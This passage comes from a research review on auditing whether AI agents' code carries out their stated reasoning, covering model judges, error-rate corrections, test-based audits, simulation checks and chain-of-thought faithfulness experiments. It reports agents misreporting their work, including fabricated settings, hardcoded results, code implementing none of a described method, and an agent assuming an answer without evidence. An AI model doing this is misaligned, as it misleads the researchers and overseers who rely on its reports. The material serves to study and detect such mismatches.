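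In the other example, the model planned a sensible way to pass two numbers between parallel programs, but its code never ran because it jumped to a label that did not exist. The judge gave the plan 2 and the implementation 0, a gap of 2. The circuit example had no gap, even though the circuit was wired differently from its description.

Many of the failures were clerical errors like this. The parser rejected 89% of first attempts in SIC-1 and 81% in BOX-256. In one BOX-256 task, Gemma-4 31B put its reasoning where the program should have been. Under the judge's instructions, such a response scores 0 for implementation, however good the plan is.

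The gap also doesn't distinguish a bug from a different method. Suppose an agent's plan to use an inverse-variance weighted mean scores 3. The script with the wrong `polyfit` weights has a local bug, so its implementation would score 2, giving a gap of 1. A script that takes a plain mean might also score 2 if the judge considers the missing weights a local bug, or 1 if the judge considers them broken logic. The score would be the same whether the agent forgot the weights or left them out because a plain mean was easier. The rubric has no place to record that the script correctly implements a different method.

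The results also don't show when code works despite a bad plan. If the agent writes "weight each value by its error" but codes the correct formula, the program passes its tests and automatically gets 3 for both plan and implementation.

### Checking one claim at a time

A finer comparison breaks the reasoning into separate claims and looks for evidence for or against each. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, published in October 2026, did this for 400 runs in which two DeepSeek and two Qwen models tried to repair real software. First, GPT-5.6-Luna read the agent's reasoning at each step and extracted every claim about the task or the existing code. It had to support each claim with an exact quotation, and a program checked that the quotation appeared in the reasoning.

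Next, an agent built on the same model checked each claim against a fresh copy of the original project. It marked each one as supported, refuted or unresolved, and had to cite evidence for either of the first two verdicts. It did not see the finished repair or the test results, which might have biased its judgement.

In the example of the numbered e-mail fields from the background section, reading the existing code is enough to show that the agent's claim about it is false. A reader who formed only a general impression of the run would probably have missed this, because the agent otherwise worked sensibly and showed none of the usual signs of failure, such as repeating the same action or leaving its repair untested.

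The procedure produced 76,537 claims, or about 191 per run, and refuted 11.2% of them. Two researchers checked 896 of the refutations and confirmed 773 (86.3%). Adjusting for the refutations they did not confirm lowers the estimated share of false claims to 9.6%. The agents were wrong in 5.5% of claims about what the task required, 13.5% of claims about how the existing code behaved, and 14.7% of claims about what a proposed fix would achieve.

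These rates measure mistaken beliefs, not departures. The study left out claims about the agent's own edits because it wanted claims that someone could check against the original project. A checker can use the same procedure to look for departures by taking the agent's commitments as the claims and the code that produced the result as the evidence. For the half-life script, the checker would mark the exponential fit and the choice of bins as supported, and the 1,000 bootstrap samples as refuted.

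The judge needs to see the whole program, not only the new lines. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a function to validate the settings for a database and claimed that the program would call it when loading its configuration. The program called such functions only for the top-level sections of the configuration, so the new one never ran. Someone who compared the function with the agent's description of it would have found a match, even though the program still accepted invalid settings.

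Refuted claims also need to be sorted by whether they caused a defect. Almost all the successful runs (96.7%) contained at least one faulty claim, but usually the agent later corrected it or the repair did not depend on it. Faulty claims led to 127 of the 188 failed repairs, but only about one in 26 of the faulty claims in those runs caused a defect. When the researchers corrected one of these claims and let the agent revise its work, the agent fixed the related defect 89% of the time. Departures of the code from the reasoning probably differ in importance too. Drawing 100 bootstrap samples instead of 1,000 makes an error bar less precise, whereas using the wrong formula can change the main result.

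### What the measured rates count

Two further studies sort mismatches between reasoning and code into categories. In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a smaller and a larger model the same reasoning, written by GPT-5-Mini, to turn into code. They tested three pairs of models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, and inspected the 174 cases in which only one model of the pair succeeded.

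Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, studied a task closer to scientific work. Their agents, based on gpt-oss-120b and qwen3-next-80b, answered multiple-choice questions about series of measurements, such as whether two series were correlated. Some agents could only query the data with Python code, while others were also given the raw numbers. A model judge, again gpt-oss-120b, filled in a questionnaire about each answer.

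The table compares their rates with those of Fan and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, whose study of 1,023 programs appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in June 2026.

| Study | Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 18.5% | Programs that fail their tests | Programs written from correct reasoning |
| Zhang and colleagues | 11.9% | Flawed reasoning | Programs that pass their tests |
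| Fan and colleagues | 24.7% | Code that does not implement its reasoning | All programs |
| Jin and colleagues | 21.3% | "Reasoning-execution misalignment" | Cases where only one of two models succeeded |
| Rechtorík and colleagues | 2–3% | The agent planned to use code but answered without it | Answers from coding agents |
| Rechtorík and colleagues | 2% | The final answer differs from the conclusion of the reasoning | Answers from coding agents |
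| Rechtorík and colleagues | 3–4% | Coding mistakes that affect the result | Answers from coding agents |

Of these numbers, only the 24.7% comes from checking whether code matches its reasoning, and it depends on the doubtful judge described above. The others count different things in different groups of programs, so it would be a mistake to average the numbers or treat them as a range for the true rate of departures.

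The 21.3% is the easiest figure to misread, because the category's name suggests that the code departed from the reasoning. It represents 37 of 174 cases. Those cases came from 2,316 comparisons, so the 37 are only 1.6% of the total, and the count excludes cases in which both models failed. The category covers correct reasoning followed by code with a missing import, inconsistent variable names or a wrong function signature. In one case, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B used a function from Python's `math` module without importing the module. Such a program crashes, so it is unlikely to lead to a wrong number in a scientific paper.

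Jin and colleagues put some clearer departures from the reasoning in other categories. In a task to find the second-smallest number in a list, the reasoning included a check for special cases, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B left out the check for lists whose elements are all equal. They filed this under "logic divergence". In another task, the reasoning involved shifting elements to the right to make room for a new one, and GPT-3.5's code wrote past the end of the list. They filed this under "type/boundary error", the largest category, with 61.5% of the cases. The share of cases in which the code failed to carry out the reasoning could therefore be well above 21.3%. Because GPT-5-Mini wrote the reasoning, these cases show how well models follow another model's plan, which may differ from how well they follow their own.

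Zhang and colleagues studied programs from OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and the failure rates depended heavily on the task. When the models wrote single functions, 12 of the 182 programs with correct reasoning (7%) failed their tests. When they had to add features to existing software, 44 of 59 (75%) failed. The combined figure, whether 18.5% or the 23% that follows from the paper's counts, mostly reflects how many tasks of each kind the study included.

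The rate of flawed reasoning behind working programs also varied by model. It occurred in 18 of Gemini's 62 passing programs, 7 of o1's 71 and none of DeepSeek-R1's 77. In the data from Fan and colleagues, 62% of passing programs had flawed reasoning, even after the team removed programs that did not match their reasoning. The studies used different problems, models and judges, and part of the difference may come from what each counted as a flaw.

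The time-series study has the lowest rates, but its judge was not asked whether the code carried out the stated method. If an agent said it would compute an autocorrelation and instead wrote working code that counted peaks, the judge would have had no specific category for the mismatch, because the wrong-method category covers methods unsuited to the question, not methods that differ from the plan. Mistakes in reasoning seem to have been a much bigger problem in this study than mistakes in coding. The judge found that agents had misinterpreted their computed results in about a third of answers.

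One of those agents planned to compute the correlation between two series, but its code kept producing syntax errors. It then wrote that it would assume a positive correlation and chose that answer. Because the agent announced the change, the answer matches its latest stated plan, even though no evidence supports the answer.

### Testing the judge

A judge's verdicts are only useful if someone has compared them with careful human labels. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did this for the judge in their study of coding sessions. Their judge compared claims in the agent's final report with the execution log, not reasoning with code, but the same test works for either. A person read 99 claims and the corresponding logs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and decided whether some action in the log supported each claim:

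| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The person and the judge agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 56%: both marked 29 as supported and 26 as unsupported. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance, given how often each marked claims as supported. The person did so for 36 claims and the judge for 66. If their decisions were unrelated, both verdicts would be "supported" for 36/99 × 66/99 = 24% of claims and "unsupported" for 63/99 × 33/99 = 21%, giving about 45% agreement by chance.

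Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this level, as a share of the largest possible excess:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) ≈ 0.19

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For comparison, the two people who checked examples for Fan and colleagues reached 0.77.

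The judge's errors were also mostly false acceptances. It accepted 37 claims that the person rejected, and rejected only 7 that the person accepted. Such a bias makes agents look more honest than they are, and a larger sample would not remove it.

The 56% agreement describes the judge's performance on the sample, not on all claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich stratified the sample by the judge's verdict, drawing claims from each category instead of at random from the whole set. If most verdicts in the full set were "supported", for example, a sample with extra "unsupported" verdicts would give a different level of agreement and a different kappa. They also sampled only claims that simple matching rules had failed to settle, which left out many of the easy ones.

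The choice of labels also matters. An earlier attempt used "supported", "partial" and "unsupported". About 77% of the judgements were "partial", and agreement was low (kappa = 0.11). The same problem may arise if judges can say that code "partly" implements its reasoning. Splitting the reasoning into separate commitments makes it easier to require a yes or no answer for each.

High agreement can mislead as much as low agreement when the fault is rare. The judge in the time-series study matched human labels 90.3% of the time. But if only 3% of answers contain a certain mismatch, a judge that never reports it will be right 97% of the time. The test covered 36 answers, so it would contain about one example of a fault that rare. Rechtorík and colleagues also used those 36 answers to choose the best of five judges, which probably inflates the winner's score somewhat. The two human annotators agreed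 only moderately (kappa 0.57), so some of the questions may not have had clear answers.

Testing a judge on cases where people have already established the difference is more informative. Fan and colleagues built 219 such pairs, each with one sound and one flawed piece of reasoning, from programs that implemented their reasoning. GPT-4-Turbo picked the sound one 63.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 66.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models would presumably do better, but anyone using one as a judge should confirm this on the kind of code being checked. To test whether a judge can detect departures from a stated method, each pair would contain one script that carries out the method and one that does not. Such tests also matter for larger documents, since judges of whole papers disagree too.

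### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If a checker knows how often the judge errs in each direction, it is possible to correct the overall rate of departures. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real departures that it flags. Its specificity is the share of matching programs that it correctly passes. Flags come from two sources, real departures that the judge catches and matching programs that it flags by mistake:

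flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a judge flags 20% of an agent's scripts, and its sensitivity is 0.7 and its specificity 0.9. Then

true rate = (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.60 ≈ 16.7%

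In 1,000 scripts, that means about 167 departures. The judge flags 117 of them and misses 50. It also flags 83 of the 833 scripts that match their reasoning, which brings the total to 200 flags. The corrected rate is fairly close to the original 20% only because the missed departures and the false alarms partly cancel out.

The corrected rate depends heavily on specificity, because most scripts match and even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. With a specificity of 0.8 instead of 0.9, the corrected rate would be zero, since false alarms could account for every flag. With 0.95, it would be 23%. Suppose the checker estimated the 0.9 by reading 50 matching scripts, of which the judge passed 45. Sampling error alone would make values from about 0.82 to 0.98 plausible, which puts the corrected rate between 4% and 26%. A checker who reads a few dozen scripts can therefore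 identify a bad judge but can't measure the rate precisely.

The correction also assumes that the judge is as accurate on the scripts nobody checked as on the ones people did. A judge tested on short textbook exercises may miss far more departures in a long simulation code, where the relevant line could be in any of several files.

A checker who has stratified the sample by the judge's verdicts cannot read sensitivity and specificity straight off the resulting table, because the table reflects how many cases of each kind the checker chose to draw. It is easier to ask what share of the flags are correct and what share of the passes are wrong. In the invented example, 117 of the 200 flagged scripts (58%) really depart from their reasoning, as do 50 of the 800 that the judge passed (6%). Adding the two groups gives 167 departures again:

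true rate = 0.20 × 0.583 + 0.80 × 0.0625 ≈ 16.7%

The 9.6% estimate in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* uses only the first half of this calculation. The researchers checked a sample of the refuted claims and removed the false alarms, but did not look for faulty claims among those the judge had accepted, so they call the figure a lower bound. If the judge had caught only a hypothetical 80% of the faulty claims, the true rate would be 12%.

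A correction of this kind cannot identify the individual errors. In the example, 83 of the 200 flagged scripts are false alarms, and a checker can tell which ones only by opening each flagged script and looking for a line that breaks the commitment. The 50 missed departures are harder to find because they are among 800 scripts that the judge passed.

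## Comparing the reasoning with the code by running tests

Suppose an agent commits to "take the inverse-variance weighted mean", and its script passes weights to `polyfit` as one over the squared error. This is a mistake, because `polyfit` multiplies the residuals by the weights before squaring them. A reader who doesn't know that could easily accept the code, since one over the squared error is the inverse variance. A dynamic audit, in which the checker runs the code and compares what happens with what the description implies, can expose the mistake even if the checker doesn't know how `polyfit` uses weights.

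### Deriving predictions from the reasoning

A stated method implies how the answer should respond to changes in the data, even if nobody knows the correct answer. The first test in the table, which makes the second laboratory's error very large, comes from the background section. The table adds four more tests of the same three scripts.

| Test | Prediction | Correct script | Plain mean | Wrong `polyfit` weights |
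|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the second error very large | 10 | 10, passes | 11.0, fails | 10, passes |
| Double both errors | No change | 10.4, passes | 11.0, passes | 10.12, passes |
| Swap the order of the measurements | No change | 10.4, passes | 11.0, passes | 10.12, passes |
| Replace 12 ± 2 with two measurements of 12 ± 2.83 | No change | 10.4, passes | 11.33, fails | 10.06, fails |
| Leave the data alone | 10.4 | 10.4, passes | 11.0, fails | 10.12, fails |

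The wrong `polyfit` weights pass the first three tests because they also favour the more precise measurement, but too strongly. Calculating the answer of 10.4 independently reveals the mistake, as before. The test in the fourth row also catches it, although fewer people would think of that test. Two independent measurements with √2 times the error carry as much information as one with the original error, so splitting a measurement this way should not change the result. The result stays the same only if the weights are inversely proportional to the square of the error.

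Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, systematically derived such tests for programs that search for the cheapest or most profitable plan under constraints. Each number in a problem description has a role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost, and the role determines how the answer may change when the number does. For example, raising a capacity can't make the best plan worse. If every requirement is zero, the cost should be zero. Swapping all the numbers for two interchangeable products should not change the best value.

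These predictions are mathematical consequences of the roles, so a program that follows the roles can't violate them. The tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct programs. An earlier method, which flagged a program if its answer moved by less than a chosen threshold, flagged 54.9% of them. The tests caught 56.1% of the main kinds of error. They also caught 40.4% of the errors that left the best value correct, which a comparison of that value with a known answer would miss.

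A failed test is therefore much stronger evidence than a passed one. Li and Hai prove that whole classes of test cannot detect certain errors. For example, a program with one coefficient wrong by a constant factor, as in a unit error, passes every test that varies one number at a time. The guarantee against false alarms also depends on identifying the roles correctly. When language models extracted the roles from the text, only 23.2% of the flags on programs with the right best value reflected real structural defects. A checker who misreads the agent's commitment will also get false alarms.

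### Calculating the answer a second way

When there are only two measurements, someone can check the code's result independently in a minute with a pocket calculator. For a longer analysis, they can write a second program from the agent's description, without looking at the first, and run both on the same small data set. The second program can be slow and simple, but it should avoid the library functions that the first one uses, since a second call to `polyfit` with the same weights would give the same wrong answer.

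The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a technique that rephrases a request several times, has a language model write a program from each version, and compares the programs' outputs on random inputs. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong or the request was ambiguous. Agreement is less informative, because programs from the same model may share a misconception about how a function works.

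Some departures barely affect the output. The half-life script from the earlier sections drew 100 bootstrap samples instead of the 1,000 stated in the agent's reasoning. The relative uncertainty of a standard deviation estimated from n samples is roughly 1/√(2n), which is about 7% for 100 samples and 2% for 1,000. An independent program that draws 1,000 samples would therefore produce a similar error bar, and a single comparison would probably not reveal the difference, although reading the line that sets the number of samples would.

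### Tests for simulations

A simulation steps a physical system forward in time according to an equation, and the equation also implies predictions that can be checked. *FEM-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for code in computational mechanics, lists checks that engineers traditionally use, including whether forces and energy balance, whether a symmetric problem has a symmetric solution, and whether the result converges as the grid becomes finer.

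Suppose an agent says it will simulate heat spreading along a uniform, insulated rod with a given diffusivity (the number that sets how fast heat spreads). The code divides the rod into cells and moves heat between neighbours. The total heat should stay constant because none can enter or leave. The hottest point should never get hotter. Measuring the rod in centimetres instead of metres, and converting the diffusivity to match, should give the same temperatures. Some starting temperatures also have an exact solution to compare with. The table shows which of these tests would catch each of four possible errors.

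| Error in the code | Total heat is constant | Hottest point never gets hotter | Same result in centimetres | Agrees with exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a small heat source | Caught | Sometimes caught | Missed | Caught |
| Reverses the sign of the diffusion term | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Divides by the grid spacing instead of its square | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
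| Uses half the stated diffusivity | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The last error resembles the wrong `polyfit` weights. The program simulates diffusion at the wrong rate but otherwise correctly, so a checker needs an expected value to compare with its output. If the rod is one metre long and the starting temperature follows half a cosine wave from one end to the other, the temperature differences should shrink by a factor of exp(−π²Dt), where D is the diffusivity and t the time. When Dt is 0.1 square metres, 37% of the original difference should remain, whereas a program that used half the diffusivity would leave 61%.

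But exact solutions exist mainly for simple cases. A program could pass this test and still be wrong for a rod made of two materials, because a test on a uniform rod never runs the code for the boundary between them. Refining the grid doesn't help much either. If the results converge, the program is probably solving some equation accurately, but it may not be the one the agent named.

Simulations that run but solve the wrong equation seem to be common. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write input files for MOOSE, a simulation package in which each building block stands for a known term in an equation. They could therefore reconstruct the encoded equations automatically and score how well the equations, starting conditions and boundary conditions matched the intended ones. When three models could repair their files using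 only MOOSE's error messages, 39–40% of the 220 cases ran but scored too low to count as the intended physics. Files counted as running even if they had only gone two seconds without an error.

Song and colleagues then tried a different kind of feedback that tested the code directly against what the model said it would do. The model first wrote down the equations it meant to solve, and the software reported where the model's input file differed from them. This reduced the share of cases that ran with the wrong physics to between 28% and 31%. Some errors remained because the model's list of equations could be wrong. The comparison also misses coefficients hidden inside complicated material definitions and doesn't check whether the grid is fine enough, so it doesn't replace tests like those for the heated rod.

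### Does running a simulation change a model's mind?

MOOSE is unusually easy to translate back into equations. Most simulation code is ordinary Python or Fortran, and a model that audits it has to infer the physics from the code. *Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this. The researchers collected 32 short Python programs that simulate heat, waves and fluid flow, and made a broken version of each that still ran, for example by reversing a sign or adding a spurious term.

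In one experiment, eight open-weight models received four descriptions of the same system: the code, the equation, a description in words and a table of simulated values. Either all four agreed or one was wrong. The models reported a disagreement 63% of the time when the code was wrong and 47% of the time when nothing was wrong, which gives a sensitivity of 0.63 and a specificity of 0.53. The correction formula for a judge's errors would divide by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is only 0.16 here, so small errors in either number would cause large errors in the estimate.

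Models also tended to misidentify the faulty item. When the code was at fault, they picked the table of values in 21% of cases. Replacing meaningful variable names with placeholders made them worse at identifying the faulty item, even when the fault was in the equation rather than the code. The models evidently relied partly on names, which is risky when auditing a function called `weighted_mean` that computes something else.

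In another experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash first judged whether a program was physically valid by reading it. They could then take up to six actions, either modifying and running the program or analysing its saved output, before giving a final verdict. Running the code improved accuracy most when accuracy from reading alone was low. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off gained 9.3 percentage points, while Gemini 3.7 Flash with high reasoning effort, which was already right 93% of the time, gained 1.9 points.

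Execution did not always help the weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, tell working programs from broken ones. Berman and colleagues counted how often a model scored the broken version of a program above the working one. With reasoning, the rate for Flash fell from 15% to 6% after execution, but it rose from 12% to 13% without reasoning.

A model could also correctly reject a program for the wrong reason. In one broken fluid simulation, Gemini 2.5 Flash saw the output fill with invalid numbers and rejected the program, but it blamed the shock speed calculation, which was correct, instead of a reversed sign elsewhere. Even with reasoning switched on, this model identified none of the actual defects in 31% of its correct rejections. Gemini 3.7 Flash always identified at least one. A model judge produced these figures, and it agreed with a human expert on at least 18 of 20 sampled cases for each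 question.

In a simulation of waves, the newer model missed a spurious force that broke a conservation law. It ran a numerical check and found that the saved values matched its expectations, but the check only tested behaviour that the faulty program had produced. For such a check to be useful, the expected values have to come from the stated physics.

In preliminary runs, a model sometimes introduced a defect while rewriting the program and then reported it as a fault in the original. To address this, Berman and colleagues showed the model the original code again before it gave its final verdict.

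### Combining both kinds of audit

Reading and running catch different faults, so it makes sense to do both. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, built a system called ReAgent that does this for research reports written by agents. It compares the report with the code, so it finds misreports, but the same steps would work with commitments from a trace. For the half-life report, which claimed a fit to bins 6 to 60 with 1,000 bootstrap samples, they would go roughly as follows:

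1. **Write claim contracts.** ReAgent turns each claim into a structured record of the method, data, settings, metric and reported result, and where in the report they appear. One contract would contain the exponential fit, the bins, the 1,000 samples and the half-life.
2. **Bind the claims to code.** It looks through the project's instructions and configuration first, then the relevant code, and links each part of the contract to the lines that implement it. Here it should find that the script draws 100 samples.
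3. **Define executable targets.** For each claim that needs a run, it specifies what to run, which resources are necessary, what output to expect and what evidence to save.
4. **Rerun the code.** One agent plans the run and another carries it out. The second agent may fix a file path or a software setting, but may not change the method, since a rerun of altered code would say little about the original.
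5. **Give a verdict.** The result is "matched", "mismatched", "blocked" or "not reproduced". The half-life would match, while the number of samples would go into the report as an inconsistency found by reading.

To test ReAgent, Shen and colleagues started with 188 projects from AutoSOTA, an automated system that tries to improve on published AI models. They excluded 92 that lacked the report, the code or, in 79 cases, a data set or trained model. The 96 projects they could audit may not be typical of those they excluded. Three Claude models searched the 96 for possible problems, and three of the researchers checked the models' findings. The researchers also inspected the projects in which the models had found nothing.

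The manual audit found at least one inconsistency in 28 of the 96 projects. Some had several:

| Inconsistency | Meaning | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive implementation discrepancy | The method exists and runs, but its core steps differ from the description | 10 |
| Data or label leakage | Test data or answers influence training or tuning | 7 |
| Fabricated settings | The code lacks the claimed settings or uses arbitrary values | 4 |
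| Omitted implementation | The described method is missing | 4 |
| Dummy implementation | The code defines the method but never uses it | 1 |
| Hardcoded results | The code contains the reported number instead of computing it | 1 |
| Fabricated data set | The code uses synthetic data or a small subset instead of the claimed data | 0 |
| Other | Undocumented settings, missing dependencies and similar problems | 6 |

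Not all of these would count as departures. Leakage is bad science even when the agent openly describes it, and a missing dependency doesn't contradict any stated method. The largest category is the most relevant. In one project, the report credited a drop in prediction error to a technique based on each person's estimated probability of receiving a treatment, but the code used a different technique.

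Another category, dynamic inconsistencies, covers code that fails to run or performs far worse than reported. The researchers confirmed the reported numbers in 33 projects, but in eight of these (24%) the code was still inconsistent with the report, compared with 20 of the other 63 projects (32%). With so few cases the difference could easily be chance, so reproducing a number is weak evidence that the described method produced it. ReAgent's static stage caught seven of the eight inconsistent projects that a rerun alone would have accepted. *ScientistOne* (2026), which audited 75 papers written by agents, reports an extreme case in which a score passed verification although the code implemented none of the method described in the agent's paper.

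Shen and colleagues compared ReAgent with OpenAI's Codex and with Static-Audit, which they adapted from an earlier method for auditing AI scientists. All three used GPT-5.4. The first two rows of the next table are calculated from the published rates.

| | Static-Audit | Codex | ReAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent projects flagged, out of 28 | 28 | 19 | 23 |
| Consistent projects flagged, out of 68 | 66 | 47 | 16 |
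| Correct static verdicts | 31% | 42% | 78% |
| Correct dynamic verdicts | – | 79% | 91% |
| Both verdicts correct | – | 35% | 71% |

Static-Audit found every inconsistent project by flagging almost every project. ReAgent did much better and got 78% of the static verdicts right, but marking all 96 projects consistent without opening them would get 71% right. Its main advantage is that it found 23 of the 28 inconsistent projects with only 16 false alarms. About three in five of its flags were correct, so a person still needs to check them.

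Separating "blocked" from "mismatched" also prevents some false accusations. One report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent could only obtain 30.66. The file that should have held the trained model was a web page, so ReAgent could not run the full method, and its lower score was not evidence against the report.

### How many discrepancies models miss

ReAgent's static stage missed five of 28 inconsistent projects, but a project counted as caught if the system flagged it at all. Finding a particular discrepancy is a harder test. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code from complaints on GitHub and published attempts to reproduce research. It adds 543 synthetic ones, made by having GPT-5 alter the code of existing projects, to cover more fields, such as physics and biology.

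The collection includes only discrepancies that change a paper's scientific method and excludes ordinary bugs, so it tests for something closer to method substitution than to implementation slips. Each of 22 models received a paper and its code and listed the discrepancies it found. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini did best on the real discrepancies, each finding 46.7%. Models did worse when the paper and code were long. When given only the code, they still found more than half as many real discrepancies as when given both, perhaps because project files summarise the paper or because the paper was in the models' training data.

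The discrepancies the models reported were usually real. A manual check of reports that matched no known case found that 94.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 85.7% of GPT-5's were valid. The models' main weakness was missing discrepancies, especially steps that appear in the code but not in the paper. Finding these requires starting from the code and judging which of its many details the paper should have mentioned.

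More recent results are much better. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which some agents extract claims from the paper and look for them in the code, while others pick out notable steps in the code and look for them in the paper. The agents also go back to the paper when a claim is too vague to settle, because a "weighted mean", for example, could use any of several weightings. GPT-5.4 found 58.7% of the 92 real discrepancies alone and 80.4% in this system, where 93.7% of its reports were correct. The system used only 7% more text than the model alone.

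The improvement from 46.7% to 58.7% is less certain, because the two studies used different judges to decide whether a model had found a discrepancy. The collection also consists of human research rather than agents' work. The new system found 45 valid discrepancies in 20 recent papers from leading AI conferences, so human researchers also write code that differs from the description.

### Editing the reasoning and regenerating the code

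None of these tests shows whether an agent's reasoning influenced its code. An agent might write out a plan and then produce the program it would have written anyway. To find out, a researcher can change the reasoning, have the agent continue from there and see whether the code changes.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced two such tests on multiple-choice questions. One cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. The other inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. In one algebra problem, 30% of people owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four, so 7.2% of everyone owned at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

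The reasoning changed the model's final answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Lanham and colleagues caution that neither test can prove that reasoning is faithful, because each can only rule out one way in which it might not be.

For code, an edit to the reasoning works best if it implies a specific new result. Suppose the measurements are 10 ± 1 and 12 ± 2, and a researcher changes "take the inverse-variance weighted mean" to "weight each value by one over its error". The answer should then be (10 × 1 + 12 × ½) / 1.5 ≈ 10.67. If the regenerated script returns 10.67, it has followed the edit. Any other change in the result might only mean that the edit disrupted the model's code generation. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses this stricter criterion for reasoning in general.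 As a control, *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) replaces the reasoning for data-analysis code with filler or scrambled text of the same length, which separates the effect of the content from the effect of having any text there.

Changing a model's reasoning does not always change its code. *RFEval* (2026) inserted misleading reasoning into several kinds of task. In about half of the failures it recorded for code generation, the model's reasoning may have changed, but the final answer did not change to match.

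### A bad idea in the plan

A trace often contains both an explanation of the problem and a plan for the code. *Poison Valleys* (Skarich, 2026) tested which matters more, using two programming tasks. The first was to repair a function in PersistQueue, a package that stores a queue of jobs in a database. The function claims several jobs at once, and the repair had to ensure that an error partway through would leave the queue unchanged. The second was to find the shortest route through a network in which the permitted roads depend on where the route began.

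Skarich wrote 11 plausible but wrong ideas for the first task and eight for the second. One explanation was that, after an error, marking each claimed job as available again was equivalent to undoing the whole operation. In the corresponding plan, the model was to record the claimed jobs and reset them one by one. This is wrong because another program could read the queue in the meantime and find jobs that were only half claimed.

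In the main comparison, each request included an explanation and a plan. In one condition only the explanation was wrong, and in another only the plan was wrong. The table gives differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Task | Failures with wrong explanation | Failures with wrong plan | Balanced difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersistQueue | 59 of 270 (21.9%) | 145 of 265 (54.7%) | 32.2 (27.0 to 38.8) |
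| Shortest route | 101 of 189 (53.4%) | 156 of 188 (83.0%) | 28.9 (21.1 to 38.6) |

The balanced difference corrects for slight differences in the mixture of models and ideas between the two conditions. For example, a strong model might fail 20% of the time and a weak one 80% of the time, wherever the bad idea appears. Suppose the strong model made 75 of 100 attempts in the first condition but only 25 of 100 in the second, and the weak model made the rest. The failure rates would then be 35% and 65%, a 30-point gap caused entirely by the mixture.

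Skarich therefore kept only the combinations of idea, model and supplied background information that occurred in both conditions, and gave each the same weight in both:

balanced failure rate = sum over combinations of (weight × failure rate for that combination)

With equal weights, both conditions in the imaginary example have a rate of 50%, so the gap disappears. In the real data, the correction hardly changed the differences, which were 32.8 and 29.6 points without it.

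The effect varied by model, from a 3.8-point decrease in failures to a 45.1-point increase on PersistQueue. Some models failed so often that their failure rate could not rise much. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, succeeded in only 1.1% of its PersistQueue attempts across all conditions. When the plan was already wrong, making the explanation wrong as well raised the failure rate by only 6.3 points on one task and 2.2 on the other, and the second increase could be due to chance.

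When an explanation and a plan conflict, then, the code tends to follow the plan, so a checker has good reason to focus mostly on specific statements about what the code will do. But the experiment covers only two artificial programming tasks, not scientific ones. Skarich also supplied the plans, and a model may treat someone else's plan differently from its own.

### Why influence doesn't establish a match

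The same results show that a plan can influence a model even when the model does not carry it out. With a wrong plan, 120 of the 265 PersistQueue programs (45%) passed, as did 32 of the 188 shortest-route programs (17%). Skarich had confirmed in advance that code implementing each wrong idea would fail, so most of the programs that passed presumably did not follow the plan. The programs that failed may not have followed it either, because unrelated errors could have made them fail. The experiment recorded which plan each model received, but Skarich inspected only 12 of the programs by hand, too few to estimate how often models followed the plan.

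Suppose an agent's reasoning calls for an inverse-variance weighted mean, but its script passes the wrong weights to `polyfit` and returns 10.12. A researcher then changes the reasoning to call for a plain mean, and the regenerated script returns 11.0. The change in output shows that the reasoning affects the code, even though the original script did not do what the reasoning said.

Code can also match the reasoning without being influenced by it. Suppose the original script returns 10.4, and the result stays the same whatever the researcher writes in the reasoning, because the model has seen the standard formula so often that it always produces it. The original code still matched the original reasoning exactly, so the reported method is the one that produced the result.

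## Causes: the agent tries to follow its reasoning and errs

A checker has to know what the agent stated in its reasoning before blaming a wrong result on an implementation slip, such as the wrong weights in the `polyfit` script. If the agent stated a wrong method, or if a study doesn't report what the agent stated, the failure shows only that the model has trouble writing correct scientific code. Most published failures show only this, but they still suggest where slips are likely.

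### The pull of familiar conventions

Many scientific formulas exist in several versions that differ in sign, scale or normalisation. If one version is far more common in a model's training data, the model may write that version even when the project needs a different one.

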